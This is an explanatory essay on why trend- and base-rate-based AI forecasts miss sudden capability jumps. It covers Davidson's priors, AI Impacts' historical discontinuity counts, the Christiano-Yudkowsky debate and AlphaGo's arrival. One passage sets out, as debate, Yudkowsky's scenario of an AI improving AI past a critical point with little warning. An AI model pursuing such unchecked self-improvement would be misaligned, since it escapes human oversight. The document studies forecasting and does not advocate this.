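# Why forecasts built on trends and base rates miss sudden jumps in AI capability

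## Three kinds of structural forecast, and what counts as a jump

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will reach some level of ability, such as beating the best human player of a game or doing most of the work people are now paid to do. Some forecasters use domain evidence, which is information from inside the field, such as the newest prototype's results, a newly published method, or the money and staff behind a new team. Others deliberately set that evidence aside and make a structural forecast, also called a base-rate model, using past rates of progress, aggregate inputs such as the supply of computing power, or how often comparable things happened in history.

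Structural forecasts of AI have a mixed record. Several famous achievements came years earlier than these forecasts implied, but at other times the same methods were more accurate than insiders who were sure that a revolution was close. It is hard to tell these situations apart in advance.

### Continuing a curve, closing a gap, counting cases

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past performance and continuing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives a current example. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. At a 50 percent success rate, this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If a system manages one-hour tasks today, a forty-hour task is 5.3 doublings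 away, so the curve reaches a full working week in about 37 months. The calculation uses no information about how the systems work, but the forecaster does have to choose the curve's shape. A quantity that went from 1 to 2 over the last seven months will reach 3 after seven more if growth is linear and 4 if it is exponential, and two data points are not enough to tell which.

Another method begins at the far end, with an estimate of how much computation the target ability requires, and asks how long the supply will take to get there:

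$$t = \frac{\ln(R/C)}{\ln g}$$

Here $R$ is the required computation, $C$ is the computation the largest projects now use, and $g$ is the factor by which $C$ grows each year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training computation for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. If the target needs 10,000 times today's amount and growth is fivefold a year, the wait is 5.7 years. Many versions use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, because a better algorithm does the same job with fewer operations.

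Nobody has measured $R$, so forecasters have estimated it from biology, using the computation performed by a brain, a human lifetime of learning, or the whole of evolution. These estimates are called biological anchors, and the best-known model built on them, Ajeya Cotra's of 2020, had a median of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. A tenfold error in $R$ moves the forecast date by 1.4 years if growth is fivefold a year, but by more than twelve years if growth is 20 percent a year.

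A forecaster can also count similar past events, which requires no trend curve. The forecaster picks a reference class, the set of past events to treat as similar, and looks up the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in that set. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) reports a 2002 finding by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl that rail projects overran their budgets by 45 percent on average, bridges and tunnels by 34 percent, and roads by 20 percent. A planner with a railway budget of 1 billion can therefore forecast a cost of 1.45 billion without studying the engineering drawings. In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg (2013) recommends that planners of a new subway set out the whole distribution of past outcomes, not just the average, and judge where their own project belongs in it.

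Counting past failures can give a rough forecast even for something that has never happened. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He treated each year since 1956, the usual founding date of the field, as one failed trial. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of another failure after $N$ failures in a row is $(N+1)/(N+2)$, so after 64 failures the chance that the next year also fails is 65 in 66. Multiplying these chances over sixteen years gives about an 80 percent chance of continued failure, and so a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this too high, because the same rule would have given the first year of research a 50 percent chance of success.

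### The outside view and the inside view

The standard defence of setting aside the details of a case and forecasting from similar cases comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they distinguished singular information, which concerns the particular case, from distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional information. They argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and that one result is the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting one's own project to finish on schedule while knowing that such projects usually run late. Judging a case by its own details was later called the "inside view", and judging it by the record of similar cases was called the "outside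 view".

Kahneman met this problem himself in the 1970s, when he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making in Israel. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recalls that the members privately estimated the rest of the work would take between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, yet he had just written down an estimate in line with everyone else's. The book took eight more years. That was within the range the expert had recalled, but Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and bases his argument on more general grounds.

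Those grounds are partly arithmetic. A project finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong, and many things can go wrong, even if each is unlikely. With ten independent mishaps at 10 percent each, the chance of at least one is 65 percent. No planner can list every possible mishap, but the record of past projects already includes their effects.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the bias among 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis. The students expected to need 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, not counting four who had still not finished when record-keeping stopped. Fewer than half finished even by their worst-case date. Their estimates were too low on average, but students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77. In another experiment, the bias disappeared when people had to connect their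 past experiences to the new prediction.

Kahneman and Tversky recommend using both kinds of information. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 percent of the time, which gives an accuracy index of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1). The corrected forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. The less accurate the editor is, the closer the forecast should stay to the average.

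They acknowledged that a forecaster who always pulls toward the average will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything seen before. But they argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, and that in most situations this is a bad trade. That seems right for a publisher with hundreds of books, but it is less reassuring when one exceptional case matters more than all the ordinary ones together. Flyvbjerg similarly concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent, although it is much more likely to be realistic given equal skill.

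Forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community offer some further support. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training against common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. Forecasters who reported using the part of the training on "comparison classes" tended to be more accurate, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. This is only a correlation, and better forecasters may have liked the technique.

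This evidence may not carry over to AI. It comes from thesis deadlines, railways and geopolitical questions, where precedents are plentiful, and people in the planning studies mostly erred by expecting things too soon. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complained that the term had come to cover trend extrapolation, deference to experts and suspicion of strange-sounding claims, all of which borrowed credibility from reference-class forecasting. He had heard Cotra's model called both an inside view and an outside view. One reader replied that the broad labels still mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. That may be so, but success at counting past cases is not evidence that extrapolating a curve through AI test scores deserves the same trust.

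Counting past cases has its own weakness, because the forecaster must decide which cases to count. Kahneman and Tversky's novel could be compared with all hardcover novels, a large class that may be too mixed to be informative, or with the same author's earlier books, which are a close match, though the new one might well fall outside their range. The choice is harder for AGI. Davidson replaced Laplace's even odds for the first year with odds drawn from four reference classes. Notable mathematical conjectures, for instance, had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. The class he found most relevant, ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, gave him a floor of 1 in 3,000, a conservative estimate of 1 in 300 and an optimistic estimate of 1 in 50.

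In Davidson's model, first-year odds of 1 in $X$ become 1 in $X + n$ after $n$ failures, so someone who started out pessimistic learns little from decades without success. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 12 percent with the optimistic first-year odds, 4 percent with the conservative odds and half a percent with the floor, all using a single reference class. After also varying what counts as a trial and when to start counting, he settled on 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

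### Measuring a jump

Words like "sudden" and "breakthrough" are too loose for judging such forecasts. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) offers something firmer. A discontinuity, in this usage, is abrupt progress far above what the past trend would have led one to expect, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

$$D = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{last}}}{r} - \Delta t$$

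The numerator is the progress since the last data point, $r$ is the past rate per year, and $\Delta t$ is the number of years that actually passed. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and a jump of more than a hundred years large. It calls a jump "robust" only when the past trend is so well formed that the new point is clearly a departure from it.

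Measured this way, the size of a jump depends on both the size of the gain and how slow earlier progress was. If the old rate had been 40 units a year, the same 200-unit gain would have come exactly when the trend predicted.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats trends as linear or exponential unless the data very clearly follow another curve, and uses the average rate over whatever earlier stretch seems to fit. If the 600 units had been growing exponentially, by a third of a percent a year, the 95-year jump would be one of 81 years. The choice of curve can matter far more in real cases. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Progress that only catches up with the old trend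 does not count as a jump. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, subtracting the years that passed leaves zero. After two unusually fast steps in a row, the researchers generally accept the faster pace as the new trend.

A surprise is different from a discontinuity. Kahneman and Tversky use "surprise" for an outcome outside the range that a forecaster gave. When people state a range they are 98 percent sure of, the truth should fall outside it 2 percent of the time, but in the studies Kahneman and Tversky cite, it typically did so more than 25 percent of the time. Some of those questions were about the distance between two cities, which is fixed. A discontinuity also need not surprise anyone who has seen the prototype. AI Impacts calculated that AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was less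 than ten years ahead of the contest's earlier trend, though that trend was only two years old.

### Four ways to miss

All three methods work only if the process that produced the past data continues. Sarma and colleagues say outright that extrapolating a curve cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. The computation formula works only if $g$ continues to hold and a given amount of computation is enough for the ability in question. Laplace's rule assumes a constant chance of success per trial, and a reference class helps only if the new case belongs in it. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that experts tend to leave such conditions unstated. For example, someone estimating a firm's revenue takes normal business conditions for granted, and the estimate no longer applies if a war or a depression comes.

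A good track record does not show that the condition will hold. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) imagines a world with a 2 percent chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe each year. Until a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who says 2 percent every year will score worse than one who says zero. There is a two in three chance of going twenty years without one.

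Still, many misses occur without any change in the process, sometimes because of the scale used to measure progress. Suppose a test gives credit only if a program gets twenty steps in a row right. If the program's error rate per step halves every year, from 40 percent to 20, 10, 5 and 2.5, its score goes from practically zero to 1 percent, then 12, 36 and 60. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two scores would expect about 5 percent in the fifth year. This is a scale error, in which the way a test awards credit makes steady progress look flat and then sudden. A forecaster who tracked the error rate per step could have predicted the rise.

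A parameter error is a wrong number in a model whose form is right, so correcting the number corrects the forecast. For example, a forecaster who assumes that computation doubles every year will predict that the 10,000-fold gap discussed earlier takes 13 years to close, but at the correct rate of fivefold growth a year, it closes in under six.

A regime shift is a lasting change in the process, so that the old rate no longer applies. It can make a forecast badly wrong without any single jump large enough to count. Suppose programs for some board game gain 20 rating points a year while people write their rules by hand, and 100 a year once the programs learn from their own games. Each year's gain would have taken five years at the old rate, so it arrives four years early, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But after five years, the programs are 400 points above the old trend.

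A jump can also come from a new entrant, a team from outside the group whose record set the trend. Suppose university groups of three or four people have competed every year at reading handwriting, and the winning score has risen by one point a year. A company then enters with fifty engineers and a hundred times the computing power and beats last year's record by 15 points, which puts the score 14 years ahead of the trend. The old trend measured the pace of small groups, which may have been much slower than the problem allowed. The jump was a single step if the company gains only one more point the year after, but if it keeps gaining ten a year, the regime has shifted as well. Real cases often mix the two.

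The remedy also depends on the kind of error. Better structural work can fix a bad scale or a wrong growth rate, but studying the old data more carefully won't reveal a company that has not yet entered the contest. To foresee its entry, someone has to notice whom it is hiring or what its prototype can already do.

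## How often past technologies jumped

Anyone who expects AI to stay on trend is assuming that jumps are rare. The most thorough attempt to count them is AI Impacts (2019), which also supplied the definition of a discontinuity used above. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. For the promising ones, they looked for something measurable, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and for historical data on it. This left them with 38 trends in 21 areas, and they measured every data point by the method described above.

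AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, but most were in records too patchy to be confident about. Only 14 were both robust and equal to more than a century of progress. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent).

| Event | What jumped | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
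| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
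| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

On average, 1.4 percent of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of its progress.

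### Which jumps could people have seen coming?

Some of these jumps are easier to explain when examined closely. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that aeroplanes got faster every year from 1903, but their speed could not affect the transatlantic record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. If the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years ahead of progress in ocean liners. By 1919 planes had improved for sixteen years, and the first to make the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner. The missile of 1957 is an even clearer case. A rocket that coasts unpowered for most of its flight must reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to beat the record by a wide margin. Grace notes that anyone watching rocket speeds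 gain on aircraft speeds could have predicted this.

The German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building until the army wanted to frighten Parisians.

Nuclear weapons did depend on new physics. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. If explosives had been improving exponentially, doubling in power twice in a thousand years, the eleven further doublings to reach nuclear weapons would have taken some 5,600 years. That is close to AI Impacts' figure, but if the improvement had been linear, the same jump would have taken three million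 years.

The trend in explosive power would not have predicted the jump that came with nuclear weapons, but physicists had some warning. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most of them came to think such weapons plausible from about 1939, six years before the first test. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the project. That spending was also evidence from within the field, but the government kept it secret.

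Whether a technology jumped also depends on what one measures. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, although the cost data are weak. Similarly, the first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

### Why the count is a loose upper bound

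The 32 percent figure does not describe technology in general. People suggested these cases because they already suspected a jump, and the researchers pursued the suggestions that looked promising. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. However, the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

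The yearly rate is even less reliable, because it depends on when each record begins. If one trend jumped once in 50 years and another never jumped in 5,000, their rates are 2 percent and zero a year, which average 1 percent. Pooling the two records instead gives one jump in 5,050 years, or about 0.02 percent a year. In the real data, the average across trends is about 0.1 percent a year, but AI Impacts gets about 0.02 percent when it pools all the years, largely because some records begin with thousands of poorly documented years.

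Whether a technology appears to have jumped can depend on how progress is measured. Nuño Sempere, the forecaster who imagined the pandemic example above, studied records for travelling around the world in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the travel time. Sempere also put the *Great Eastern* only about 41 years ahead, because he measured length and counted the years until a longer ship appeared. AI Impacts got its figure of 400 years by comparing the ship's tonnage and displacement with the earlier rate of growth.

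Jumps were also more common in features that mattered less. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature that was not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The jump in ship size illustrates why, since the *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. If AI resembles the other 22 trends, the headline figures overstate its chance of jumping.

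Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. One was the ratings of the best chess programs, which rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. The other was performance in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won. But two trends are a small sample, and neither covers Go, where people dispute whether AlphaGo was a jump.

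A ten-year jump is also much harder to achieve in a fast-moving field. A commenter on Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a secret AI project on the scale of the wartime nuclear programme, costing about $1 trillion when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI computation was then growing, this ten-thousandfold leap in spending would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. Almost everyone would notice such a jump, but it would be too small to count under AI Impacts' ten-year test.

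### A less selected sample

In his post, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably had not been looking for jumps. He read about each one and judged for himself whether it had a discontinuity, without requiring numerical data. He thought 19 did, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", including those in aviation, printing and radar, which gives a base rate of 24 percent for big discontinuities.

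Sempere's 12 big jumps in 50 technologies are a lower share than AI Impacts' 32 percent, even though his standard was looser. He guessed that a careful investigation would confirm a third of them as large and robust, leaving about 4 technologies in 50. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight of the technologies on his list, which allows a small check on that guess. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, and the data supported three. Applying that proportion to all 12 would leave about five in 50, so roughly one technology in ten seems reasonable, though the sample is tiny.

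Sempere's yearly rate is about ten times AI Impacts' rate. He left out printing and counted years from 1750, or from when work on the technology began if that was later. The average wait for the first big jump was then 88 years, or roughly 1 percent a year. But he calculated this wait only for technologies that did jump. If just one in ten ever has a large, robust jump, the rate for a technology picked at random falls to about 0.1 percent a year, which matches AI Impacts' rate. Both rates depend on when counting starts, so the match is less impressive than it looks. When Sempere included printing and counted every technology's full history, his average wait was 1,055 years.

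For AI, he raised his estimate to a 30 percent chance of a large, robust jump at some point, with a chance of perhaps 2 percent a year if AI is the kind of technology that has one. He admitted he had no principled way to make this adjustment. One reason he gave was that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a jump. Readers disagreed, and the answer again depended on the measure. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest model of a few months before, but its accuracy at predicting text was close to the trend.

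### One trend, or any trend

A low rate for each trend is compatible with a high chance of a jump somewhere. If each new data point has a 1.4 percent chance of being a large jump, and the points are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 points is

$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{50} \approx 0.51$$

Suppose ten AI benchmarks each receive five new record scores. The chance that a particular benchmark jumps is about 7 percent, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about even. A forecaster who is right to bet against a jump on each benchmark can therefore still be wrong to expect a year without one. Pointing to the benchmark that jumped, after the fact, does not show that the forecast for it was unreasonable.

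The assumption that jumps are independent probably doesn't hold for AI benchmarks. Many benchmarks improve for the same reasons, such as a better training method or a larger computing budget, so their jumps would tend to come together. That makes the chance of seeing at least one jump lower than it would be if they were independent, and the chance of seeing several at once higher.

The historical data also cannot settle whether to count the chance of a large jump in AI per data point or per year. In AI Impacts' data, rates of 1.4 percent per point and 0.1 percent per year are roughly compatible, because records for ships and bridges come years apart. But a busy AI benchmark might produce ten records in a year, which would make the chance of a large jump that year 13 percent by the first rate and 0.1 percent by the second. Thirteen percent seems far too high, since frequent records tend to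 be small steps, but the lower figure comes from centuries in which hardly anybody was working on most of these technologies.

### A hazard rate for general AI

Davidson's semi-informative priors, introduced above, apply this sort of reasoning directly to AGI. The model does not ask whether some trend will jump. It gives a hazard rate, meaning the chance that AGI arrives in the next trial if it has not arrived so far:

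$$E(p) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

The first trial has a 1 in $N$ chance of success, and $n$ trials have since failed. The remaining term, $v$, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how stubbornly the forecaster holds on to the initial odds. Starting from 1 in 100, a hundred failures lower the chance to 1 in 110 if $v$ is 10, to 1 in 200 if $v$ is 1, and to 1 in 1,100 if $v$ is 0.1. Davidson finds the first change too small and the last too large, and mostly uses 1. In that case the chance of success within the next $m$ trials simplifies to

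$$P = \frac{m}{N + n + m - 1}$$

With his central odds of 1 in 300, 64 years without success from 1956 to 2020, and 16 more years to 2036, the probability is 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

The forecaster must also decide when the trials began. Besides 1956, Davidson considers much earlier dates and 2000, which is roughly when a large project could first afford as much computing power as a brain may use. The table shows the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.

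| Odds for the first year | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

As Davidson says, the last column is misleading because it counts a Bronze Age year and a modern year as equal attempts. When he weights each year by the pace of technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as about 139 modern years, and the central estimate goes back up to 3.1 percent.

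Davidson's second version counts each 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as a trial, instead of each calendar year. He takes 4.3 percent annual growth as typical of research and estimates that AI research grows by about 11 percent a year, so each calendar year contains about two and a half ordinary years' worth of trials. This raises the central estimate from about 4 percent to 8 percent. A third version counts 1 percent increases in the computation used for the largest AI system. Its estimate is 15 percent, partly because Davidson gives half the weight to a late start.

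The headline estimate of an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 comes from combining these versions. Years, researchers and computation each get 30 percent of the initial weight, and the remaining 10 percent goes to AGI being impossible. The same combination gives a 20 percent chance by 2100. Davidson says he set the weights by intuition.

Very optimistic starting odds can lower the final forecast in such a mixture. In a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson considers someone who gives 20 percent to "AGI is impossible" and 80 percent to Laplace's rule, which sets even odds of AGI in the first year. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years without AGI are so surprising that this person becomes 92 percent sure AGI is impossible and gives it a 1.6 percent chance by 2036. With starting odds of 1 in 100, the chance is 6.3 percent, because decades of failure are then not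 very surprising.

The model's main limitation is that it ignores how close researchers have come to AGI. The calendar version counts each year without AGI as one failure, whether AI systems improved enormously or not at all. Davidson calculated that his 8 percent would fall to about 4 percent if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2028, whatever else happened in the meantime. He acknowledges that some people consider the evidence he leaves out the most important.

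His inputs could also simply be inaccurate. His more conservative path assumes that spending on the largest system rises to $100 million by 2036 and that computation becomes a hundred times cheaper, so the largest system would use about 2,200 times as much computation as in 2020. At the fourfold to sixfold yearly growth that Sarma and colleagues estimate, that increase would take about five years instead of sixteen.

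### Does this record bind AI?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have argued for years about whether AI should follow the usual pattern. Christiano expects AI to improve fairly continuously and predictably, but he does not conclude that it will be safe, or even that the danger will arrive gradually. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive advance could come abruptly, with little warning from earlier trends.

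Christiano's best argument is that incentives make most progress gradual, by most measures, in fields with a lot of money and impact. When a technology is obviously valuable, many people work on it and try many approaches. New ideas usually start out worse than the technology they will replace. In a large field, people notice them and invest in them before they pull ahead, as happened with solar power and digital computers. Observers can then track both technologies and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. Christiano allows that a big private project can surprise outsiders by keeping quiet for a while, but he thinks this is becoming harder.

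Yudkowsky replies that the world is not so good at finding and funding valuable ideas. Small startups sometimes succeed where large companies have failed, which would be odd if well-funded organisations had already tried everything promising. Christiano answers that startups rarely seem to make rapid, unpredictable progress toward a technological goal, and that such cases account for a very small share of all progress. Both could be right about startups, but they disagree about whether the most important advance in AI would be one of these rare cases.

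Yudkowsky uses nuclear physics to illustrate an argument about AI. As Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, the analogy is to a pile of uranium going from nearly inert to extremely reactive, not to the power of the bomb. Suppose each splitting atom causes $k$ others to split, on average. One initial split leads to ten in all when $k$ is 0.9 and a hundred when $k$ is 0.99, but once $k$ exceeds 1 the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Someone who extrapolated from the quiet early stages would be disastrously wrong. Yudkowsky argues that an AI good enough at improving AI could similarly reach a point where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size.

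Christiano responds that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it, so the feedback should begin slowly and visibly. He also thinks the argument from criticality fails unless one entirely rejects his claims about crowded, valuable fields. He says people could have given excellent, specific reasons to expect nuclear weapons to be an exception, but nobody has given comparable reasons for AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly argues that feedback loops are common but very few run fast and far enough to dominate everything else.

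Yudkowsky's other main precedent is human evolution. Humans are vastly more successful at technology than chimpanzees, although the two lineages separated recently by evolutionary standards and have similar brains in many ways. This suggests that a modest change in design can bring an enormous change in ability. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technological ability, so it could leave easy gains untouched for a long time, while AI companies are deliberately looking for them. AI Impacts gives the same answer, and adds that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to greater individual intelligence. This reply is good as long as developers know which abilities to aim for, but weaker if nobody is measuring the crucial ability.

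The historical count partly supports both sides. Jumps were rare in measures close to a product's purpose, which fits Christiano's view. His view also gains support because a jump is less likely at a specified moment than at some time in a technology's history. Even at 1 percent a year, the chance of a jump in the decade when AI reaches human level is only about 10 percent. But nobody has properly tested his central claim that trends jump less often when people put more effort directly into improving them, which Grace lists as an open question.

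Some of the evidence supports Yudkowsky. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a jump. Superconductors are the most striking example. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, but a new family of ceramics exceeded that limit in 1986 and 1987. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and afterwards rose by 5.7. Christiano could accept all of this, because he allows that a new approach may change the pace and claims mainly that people will see it coming a few years ahead. But a few years' warning is little help to someone forecasting a decade ahead. Over ten years, the new rate added 57 kelvin to the record, while a forecast based on the old rate would have predicted only 4.

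## Go: how AlphaGo arrived before it was expected

The board game Go tests Christiano's claim that people usually see a new approach coming. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list in which AI Impacts called recent Go programs a particularly important case to examine. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Many Go players and programmers had thought such a win was about ten years away.

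In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed to make the game even measures the gap in strength. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan, with each step worth roughly one stone. Professionals have a separate scale of nine dan grades, which are much closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts each professional grade as a third of a stone and treats a professional 9 dan as equal to an amateur 9 dan.

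### A stone a year

A chess program lists the possible moves, the replies, and the replies to those, and then scores the positions it reaches. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explained why this did not work in Go. A chess player has about 40 moves to choose from, while a Go player can have more than 250. Scoring a Go position is also very hard, because the value of each stone depends on all the others.

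From about 2005, programmers got around the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. The program takes a candidate move, plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeats this "play-out" many thousands of times. If move A leads to a win in 73 percent of play-outs and move B in 54 percent, A looks better. The program then gives more play-outs to the promising moves and explores them more deeply. Extra computing power had done little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info. Monte Carlo programs could make use of it because play-outs are easy to divide among many processors.

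Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was less steady over shorter periods. In a yearly challenge against young trainee players, the handicap that programs needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not fall over another three years. Zen, a leading program, gained close to one dan a year on KGS, an online Go server. In 2012 Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a professional 9 dan, with a four-stone handicap, and in 2013 another program, Crazy Stone, did the same against Yoshio Ishida, also a 9 dan.

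People who predicted when a program would win without a handicap usually said in about ten years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, gave roughly that figure in a Wired article of 12 May 2014, which American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014) summarises. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. Schaeffer and his co-authors, who had helped write a strong program, noted in July 2014 that progress had slowed and said only that programs would "eventually" match the best humans.

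A ten-year forecast is hard to get from the trend, however. The best programs were at about 6 dan, three stones below a professional 9 dan on computer-go.info's scale. At one stone a year, they would close that gap in three years. A forecaster would get ten years by counting every grade from amateur 6 dan to professional 9 dan as a full stone, but the professional grades are less than a stone apart. The three-stone figure is rough, since rating systems differ and the very best professionals are stronger than an ordinary 9 dan. Even so, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011, predicted superhuman play in four years, and was only about a year off.

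### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind started AlphaGo around 2014 to see how well a neural network could play Go. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, and training changes them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

AlphaGo's policy network took in a position and proposed moves. It first learned to predict the moves people had played in games on the KGS Go server. DeepMind then had versions of the network play each other and adjusted it to favor moves that led to wins. The improved network beat the version trained only on human games 80 percent of the time. It also beat Pachi, an established Monte Carlo program, in 85 percent of games without looking ahead.

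A second network, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. The chess approach had failed at Go because it lacked a good estimate of this kind. When DeepMind trained the value network on the human games, it memorised who had won each one and judged new positions badly. The team therefore had AlphaGo's policy network play itself to generate 30 million different games, and trained the value network on those instead.

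During a game, AlphaGo combined both networks with Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network directed the search toward a few plausible moves. At each new position, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick play-out, in which a simpler policy chose the moves. It used these results to decide which branches to explore next and eventually which move to play.

### Two matches, and the bets on them

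Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, lost all five formal games to AlphaGo but won two of the five informal games, which allowed less time per move. AlphaGo's eight wins out of ten fit DeepMind's ratings, which put it about 250 Elo points above him. A lead of $d$ Elo points means odds of $10^{d/400}$ to 1, so 250 points gives an 81 percent chance of winning each game.

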